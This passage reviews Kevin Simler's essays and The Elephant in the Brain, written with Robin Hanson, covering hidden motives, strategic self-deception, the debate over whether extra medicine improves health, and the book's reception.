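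A reader called Seth said he might simply enjoy building the fence. He had once happily pulled weeds and broken rocks at an ashram, work he would normally have hated. Simler accepted that he had been inconsistent, since he had written about the pleasure of celebrating heroes but not the pleasure of the work itself. Marc Hamann argued that people also need a sense of who belongs to their tribe. Simler said he had left this out to see whether a group could manage without it, and conceded that perhaps it couldn't.

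The most serious difficulty comes from his own earlier essay. If people admire a hero because they want a useful ally, they should admire anyone who looks useful, whether or not that person has helped the group. Simler says as much when he notes that people can also earn prestige by running a marathon or learning the piano. In an office full of self-promoters, the best self-promoter may well be the most useful friend. His rule about whom people *should* admire would prevent this, but self-interest alone gives them no reason to follow it. The arrangement works best where members can easily see who did what, as ten owners of a restaurant can. Ribbonfarm's *Inequalities* (2016), posted three weeks later, called the model's resemblance to present-day society "vague", though not as a criticism.

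Simler had made a bolder claim in *Social Status Follow-up Thoughts*, a sequel to the status essay, where he suggested that without prestige, cooperation in groups "may be literally impossible", even for wolves and lions. But wolf packs are usually families, and animals often help their relatives because relatives share their genes. In a note to the 2016 essay he takes a position that is easier to defend, listing such help among the other known causes of cooperation and claiming only that it can't hold together large groups of self-interested individuals.

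His last essay for the blog, "The Leaning Tower of Morality", takes up the altruism he had left out. It begins with a picture of a leaning tower, with pure selfishness on the ground floor, trading favours in the middle, and, in the penthouse, people who would die for a stranger. Simler asks what keeps the tower standing.

*The Elephant in the Brain* came out soon afterwards and reuses several of these ideas. Simler and Hanson separate prestige from dominance in their chapter on competition, and compare prestige to a person's price on the market for friends. They use the distinction again in the chapter on body language, which is also the subject of "Honesty and the Human Body". Their chapter on religion returns to rituals that require sacrifice as a way to show loyalty. The superorganism essay also touches on the book's main subject, hidden motives. Simler writes that people who support a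 cause against their own group's interests typically do so because they feel it is right, though he thinks they really want their peers' approval.

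## Writing The Elephant in the Brain with Robin Hanson

Robin Hanson is an associate professor of economics at George Mason University in Virginia who helped pioneer prediction markets, where people bet on future events. He also writes the blog Overcoming Bias. Simler had admired him for years before they worked together.

### How the book came about

A *hidden motive* is a reason for someone's behaviour that they don't admit, often not even to themselves. According to the book's introduction, Hanson first noticed such motives in 1998, when he had just finished a doctorate in abstract economic theory and was starting a two-year research post in health policy. He found that people in rich countries bought far more medicine than they needed to stay healthy, yet took little interest in its quality. In one study, only 8% of patients about to have dangerous heart surgery would pay $50 to learn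 nearby hospitals' death rates for the operation.

Simler came to the subject through *Hierarchy in the Forest* by the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who analyses human societies with the concepts researchers use for chimpanzees. Simler saw the same politics in startups, where people compete for status but seldom talk about it. His early Ribbonfarm essays discuss similar ideas.

Simler proposed the book. In his launch post on Melting Asphalt, he says he described it to Hanson as an "alternative to a PhD". He had already left one doctoral programme and didn't want to spend five years on another, but a book would also involve long research and leave him with something to show for it. He added that writing the book didn't make him an expert in anything. He also admits in the book, as Publishers Weekly noted in its 2017 review, that it was partly a "vanity project" to get his name on a cover.

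It isn't clear when Simler and Hanson began the book or who wrote which parts. Oxford University Press published it in January 2018, and Simler says they finished the manuscript more than a year and a half earlier, so it must have been done by about mid-2016. The medical material builds on Hanson's earlier work, including his 2007 article "Cut Medicine in Half". Simler reused a few dozen paragraphs from his blog, but says the rest was new. Oxford sent the manuscript to seven academic reviewers, who all liked it.

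### Why people might hide motives from themselves

Simler and Hanson set out their argument in four steps:

1. People constantly judge one another's motives, because they want to know who would make a good friend, ally, lover or leader.
2. Everyone therefore gains by playing up their generous motives and playing down their selfish ones.
3. They do this in their thoughts as well as their words, because conscious thought is partly a rehearsal for what they might say.
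4. In politics, opponents are quick to expose each other's selfish motives. In areas such as medicine, where almost everyone has the same motives to hide, nobody has much reason to point them out.

The third step is *strategic self-deception*, the theory that people hide their motives from themselves to hide them better from others. Simler and Hanson take it from the biologist Robert Trivers. Suppose an employee organises a charity run, partly to impress her boss. If she were aware of that motive, she would have to watch what she said, and a colleague might notice her discomfort when someone praised her kindness. If she believes she is doing it only for the charity, she has nothing to hide.

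This also bears on why people don't simply lie, the question "Crony Beliefs" left open. Simler and Hanson say that hiding knowledge from oneself helps only when other people can partly see into one's mind and reward or punish what they see. On this theory, people have no reason to deceive themselves about things others don't judge, such as where they left their keys.

Much of the book's background evidence comes from animals. Primates groom each other's fur for much longer than they need to keep it clean, and gelada baboons spend 17% of their daylight hours on it. Larger species have more fur but don't groom more, as they should if grooming were only about hygiene. Species that live in larger groups do groom more, and the primatologist Robin Dunbar concluded that grooming builds alliances. Grooming partners share food and back each other up in fights.

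Simler and Hanson's other main example is the Arabian babbler, a small brown bird that competes to be helpful. High-ranking males push food down the throats of birds that don't want it, and chase lower-ranking males off guard duty to take their place. Males that help more gain prestige, which brings them more chances to mate and makes the others less likely to drive them out of the group.

These cases show that a behaviour can serve a purpose the animal doesn't know about. Strategic self-deception also requires the animal's brain to hide that purpose from it, which these cases don't show. A baboon can enjoy grooming without ever having had a theory of alliances to suppress.

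The blogger Artir Kel pressed this point in Nintil's *it is about signaling! :)*, a review of about 21,000 words, and again in Nintil's *Ad hoc explanations*, a rejoinder to Hanson. Kel thinks there is plenty of evidence that people's thinking is biased, but little evidence that the brain keeps a true account of its motives and gives the conscious mind a false one. He accepts that self-deception is everywhere if the term covers every convenient bias, but the claim is then much less surprising.

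Hanson replied that the book doesn't try to settle how far people are lying and how far they are unaware. He has since explained in *Hidden Motives*, a Minds Almost Meeting conversation with his co-host Agnes, that he and Simler were interested in "distal" motives, the causes that originally shaped a behaviour, such as genetic or cultural evolution. This focus makes the theory easier to defend, but it weakens the third step, which is about what people know of their own minds.

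### Ten areas of life

The first part of the book explains why people would hide their motives, and the second covers hidden motives in ten areas of life. In each area, Simler and Hanson look for behaviour that doesn't fit the reasons people usually give, and suggest a purpose that fits better.

| Area | Usual explanation | Hidden purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Body language | Expressing feelings | Negotiating status |
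| Laughter | Reacting to something funny | Showing that one is only playing |
| Conversation | Exchanging information | Showing off mental ability |
| Consumption | Getting useful things | Signalling wealth and other qualities |
| Art | Enjoying the work itself | Showing off skill or good taste |
| Charity | Helping people | Signalling wealth and compassion |
| Education | Learning | Showing employers intelligence and diligence |
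| Medicine | Getting well | Showing that one cares |
| Religion | Acting on beliefs | Building a community and proving loyalty to it |
| Politics | Improving the country | Showing loyalty to one's side |

Simler and Hanson say their contribution is to apply the idea of self-deception to institutions, because people who share a hidden motive can end up building schools and hospitals that serve it. They don't claim to have discovered self-deception itself.

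Charity shows how the method works. Jason Brennan, a professor of business at Georgetown University, summarises the evidence in *You Should Read Simler and Hanson's Elephant in the Brain*. Hardly any donors research how much good a charity does, and fewer than 3% will change a planned gift to do more good. But people give more when others are watching, when someone they know asks them, and after experimenters prompt them to think about sex or dating. Simler and Hanson infer that donors largely want to look generous. They don't deny that people also have real moral motives, and Brennan notes that the signals wouldn't work if everyone were a sociopath.

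Kel objected that most donors aren't trying to do as much good as possible. Someone who gives to the hospice that cared for her mother may want to help that hospice in particular, and she would say so if anyone asked. This is a good answer to the evidence about research, but it doesn't explain why she would give more when other people are watching.

### Medicine

Simler and Hanson write that medicine is often very effective, and mention vaccines, emergency care and the care of newborn babies. They question whether "marginal" medicine, the extra care that some people get and others don't, improves health. For example, they ask whether $7,000 of medicine a year makes people healthier than $5,000 does.

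Simler and Hanson begin by comparing regions. Patients in high-spending regions get more treatment than patients elsewhere but don't seem any healthier for it. This comparison could mislead if, say, those regions have sicker people to start with, so they turn to randomized experiments.

The most important study is the RAND Health Insurance Experiment of the 1970s, in which researchers gave people different insurance plans and tracked their health. The plans ranged from free care to one under which a family paid for almost everything until it had spent $1,000, or about $5,000 in today's money. Researchers assigned the plans at random, so the groups should have been equally healthy at the start. In *Response to Scott Alexander on Medical Effectiveness*, Hanson writes that the experiment covered 7,700 people over three to five years, and that those who consumed 30–40% more medicine were no healthier.

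Simler and Hanson call their explanation "conspicuous caring". They compare medicine to kissing a child's bruise, which comforts the child and shows that someone is on their side. A patient's spouse insists on a doctor's visit, a friend looks after the children, and a boss extends a deadline. The patient gets support, and the helpers hope for a little loyalty in return. A daughter who suggested that her father skip an expensive scan might seem to care less than her brother, so the family pays for the scan. In *Why we have to lie to ourselves* (2018), an 80,000 Hours interview, Hanson gives the example of a king whose doctors used extreme treatments. He suspects they needed the public to see that they had done everything possible.

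If the point of medicine is to show care, visible effort matters more than a hospital's death rate, which would explain why patients ask for so few statistics. But the RAND result supports the theory only indirectly. It suggests that people buy medicine that does them little good, and they might do that because they don't know any better.

Kel argued that people buy too much medicine because the body is hard to understand, people often recover without treatment, and both doctors and patients tend to overestimate how much treatment helps. He also argued that doctors order unnecessary care because they fear lawsuits. Hanson answered that ignorance alone would lead people to buy too little medicine as often as too much, so Kel needed extra assumptions to explain why they always err toward too much. Kel replied that he had evidence for those assumptions, including surveys of doctors and patients.

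Kel also asked why people don't give each other healthcare as a present if it is a way to show they care. Simler and Hanson could reply that in a sense people do, since the book describes employers and governments that pay for insurance as hoping for loyalty in return. This reply is weak because few people feel much loyalty to whoever pays their premiums.

The two men then tried to agree on a bet. Kel expected waste to shrink as medical knowledge improved, so that rich countries would eventually spend a smaller share of their income on health. Hanson offered $10,000 at even odds that the share would rise over the next ten years in the richest quarter of countries. Kel wanted forty years. Neither version would have tested conspicuous caring well, since health spending can also rise because people live longer or new treatments are expensive.

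### The exchange with Scott Alexander

In April 2024 the psychiatrist Scott Alexander criticized the medical evidence itself on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He was responding to Hanson's later writing, not the book, and thought Hanson was saying that medicine doesn't work at all.

Alexander began with people who already have a serious illness, because better food or sanitation should make less difference to their survival. The share of heart attack patients who died within 30 days fell from 20% in 1995 to 12.4% in 2015, even though the later patients were on average 2.7 years older. Five-year survival with congestive heart failure has risen from 29% to 60% since 1970.

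He then argued that the insurance experiments were too weak to detect such gains. Better insurance has to lead to more doctor's visits, more diagnoses and more treatment before it can improve anyone's health, and some of the effect disappears at every stage. He worked through an example from Oregon, which held a lottery in 2008 for places in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for poor people. About 17.5% of the insured group took diabetes drugs, against 12.5% of the others. The drugs lower a standard measure of blood sugar by about one percentage point, so the average difference between the groups should have been about

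$$(0.175 - 0.125) \times 1 = 0.05$$

percentage points. The researchers could not rule out anything between a fall of 0.1 and a rise of 0.1. They would have reported "no significant effect" even if the drugs worked exactly as well as doctors think.

Hanson pointed to a larger experiment in Karnataka, India, where free hospital insurance greatly increased insurance use but had no clear effect on health. But by his figures, annual use at the end of the study was only 2.56% in the free-insurance groups, compared with 0.64% in the comparison group. Extra care for about two people in a hundred could hardly change a group's average health.

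The RAND result isn't entirely negative either. People with free care had better eyesight, which Hanson attributes to glasses, and lower blood pressure, which he dismisses as luck. A difference that large would occur by chance about 3% of the time, and the researchers checked about 30 measures, so roughly one such result would be expected. Alexander replied that luck should affect everyone equally, but the improvement was three times as large among people who started with high blood pressure. Those people were also 20 percentage points more likely to get treatment if their care was free. The RAND researchers estimated that free care would prevent about 11 deaths per 1,000 high-risk fifty-year-old men over five years. That benefit is small for the population as a whole, but it means "no healthier" is too strong.

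The best evidence for health gains came from an accident at the American tax authority. It meant to write to 4.5 million households that had paid a fine for being uninsured, but ran out of money after writing to 3.9 million of them, chosen at random. The letters persuaded some people to get insurance. Among previously uninsured people aged 45 to 64, there was one fewer death over two years for every 1,648 people who were sent a letter.

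Hanson doubted this too. The result was strongest for the age range the researchers had chosen, and two of the five other ranges they tested gave nothing close to significance. Their main estimate was also implausibly large. If each month of insurance cut deaths by 10.1%, and the effect were the same for 24 months, the insured would die at

$$(1 - 0.101)^{24} \approx \frac{1}{13}$$

of the rate of the uninsured. Jacob Goldin, one of the researchers, answered in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Hanson And Health Care*. He said they had chosen the age range to give the best chance of detecting an effect, and that the first months of insurance needn't help as much as later ones. The two groups had died at the same rate before the letters went out, and the gap grew afterwards. He agreed that the size of the effect was very uncertain. His evidence that insurance saves some lives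 is fairly convincing, but it gives little idea of how many.

The argument about Hanson's position ended more peacefully. Alexander asked in *Response to Hanson On Health Care*, on Astral Codex Ten, how anyone could cut medicine in half without knowing which half worked. Hanson replied in *Second Response to Alexander on Medicine*, on Overcoming Bias, that people can tell better treatments from worse ones by asking how strongly a doctor recommends a treatment, whether low-spending regions use it, or whether they would pay for it themselves. Alexander said he basically agreed and apologised for his suspicion, though he still disagreed about the insurance studies.

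Goldin had by then drawn attention to a study that makes the last of those questions look dangerous. The study relied on a quirk in Medicare, the American public insurance for older people, that gave 65-year-olds different drug budgets depending on their birth month. Those with smaller budgets took fewer drugs and were more likely to die. Patients at the highest risk, such as those likely to have a heart attack, cut back most on the drugs that would have helped them most. Stopping a drug may be worse than never starting it, but these patients were clearly bad at judging which medicine they could do without.

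People can use a treatment to show that they care even if it works, so none of this disproves conspicuous caring. Alexander mentioned in the same post that he sees some patients more often than he thinks they medically need because it makes them feel more comfortable. He doesn't know why it does, but Simler and Hanson's theory could explain it. The later evidence does, however, weaken their claim that extra medicine has so little effect on health that its use needs a special explanation.

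Simler isn't known to have taken part in the exchange. As co-author, he shares responsibility for the book's claims about marginal medicine and conspicuous caring, but the proposal to cut medicine in half is Hanson's own. Hanson also gave his own estimate, in Conversations with Tyler's *Robin Hanson on Signaling and Self-Deception*, that signalling explains "well over 90 percent" of human behaviour in rich societies. The book says only that hidden motives are common and important.

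### Reception

Brennan was one of the referees for Oxford University Press, and later published some of his comments. He called the manuscript the most fascinating of the 30 or so books he had refereed, and thought it gave psychology the unified theory the field lacked. He also wrote that it "rigorously explains almost everything". This praise points to a risk, because a theory that can find a hidden motive behind any behaviour is hard to prove wrong.

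Publishers Weekly called the book "a fascinating and accessible introduction to an important subject" and liked that Simler and Hanson examined their own motives. Hammond (2018), in *Book Review — The Elephant in the Brain*, found it entertaining and insightful. In The New Yorker, John Lanchester praised the material on education but thought the book stretched a worthwhile argument too far. In New York magazine, Park MacDougald criticised its reliance on social psychology, where many well-known findings have failed to replicate. He had reason to worry about results such as the finding that thoughts of dating make people more generous.

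Kel's review was the most thorough. He recommended buying the book for its ideas but disputed it area by area. He argued, for instance, that people already understand body language well enough, so hidden motives aren't needed to explain why schools don't teach it. Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias in *A LONG review of Elephant in the Brain* and noted that the review was more than a sixth as long as the book. He admitted that he and Simler hadn't proved that the motives they proposed were the central ones. Kel then said he had overestimated how confident Hanson and Simler were, partly because a major academic press had published the book.

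Simler and Hanson wrote that they expected most readers to accept only about 70% of the book, and Simler said in his launch post that they had "almost certainly overstretched our case in a number of areas". That is reasonable for a book meant to start a discussion, but they didn't say which 30% they were least sure of.

### The call for more cases

On the day the book was published, Hanson said in Overcoming Bias' *Ten Could be Twenty or More* that he most hoped others would continue the work. He invited readers to choose another area of life full of puzzling behaviour and look for motives that would explain it. According to Marginal Revolution's *Elephant in the Brain* (2018), the economist Tyler Cowen asked Hanson over lunch whose status should fall because of the book, and Hanson named policy analysts.

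Hanson looked back on the book in September 2026, in the Overcoming Bias post *What Hidden Motives Imply*. The book had sold more than 60,000 copies, up from the 52,000 he had reported in 2024. But few readers had gone on to uncover hidden motives in other areas, and he and Simler hadn't either. Simler's next long essays were about networks and epidemics.

Hanson's explanation is partly that reviewers treated the book as psychology, and told him and Simler that psychologists had long accepted its thesis. Experts on other areas of life, whom the two most wanted to persuade, mostly didn't review it because it didn't seem to belong to their field. In the introduction, he and Simler had predicted a different problem. They doubted that any large group would accept the thesis, because better minds had proposed similar ideas to little effect. Hanson found the lack of successors suspicious, and admitted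 that he hadn't worked out many of the theory's straightforward implications.
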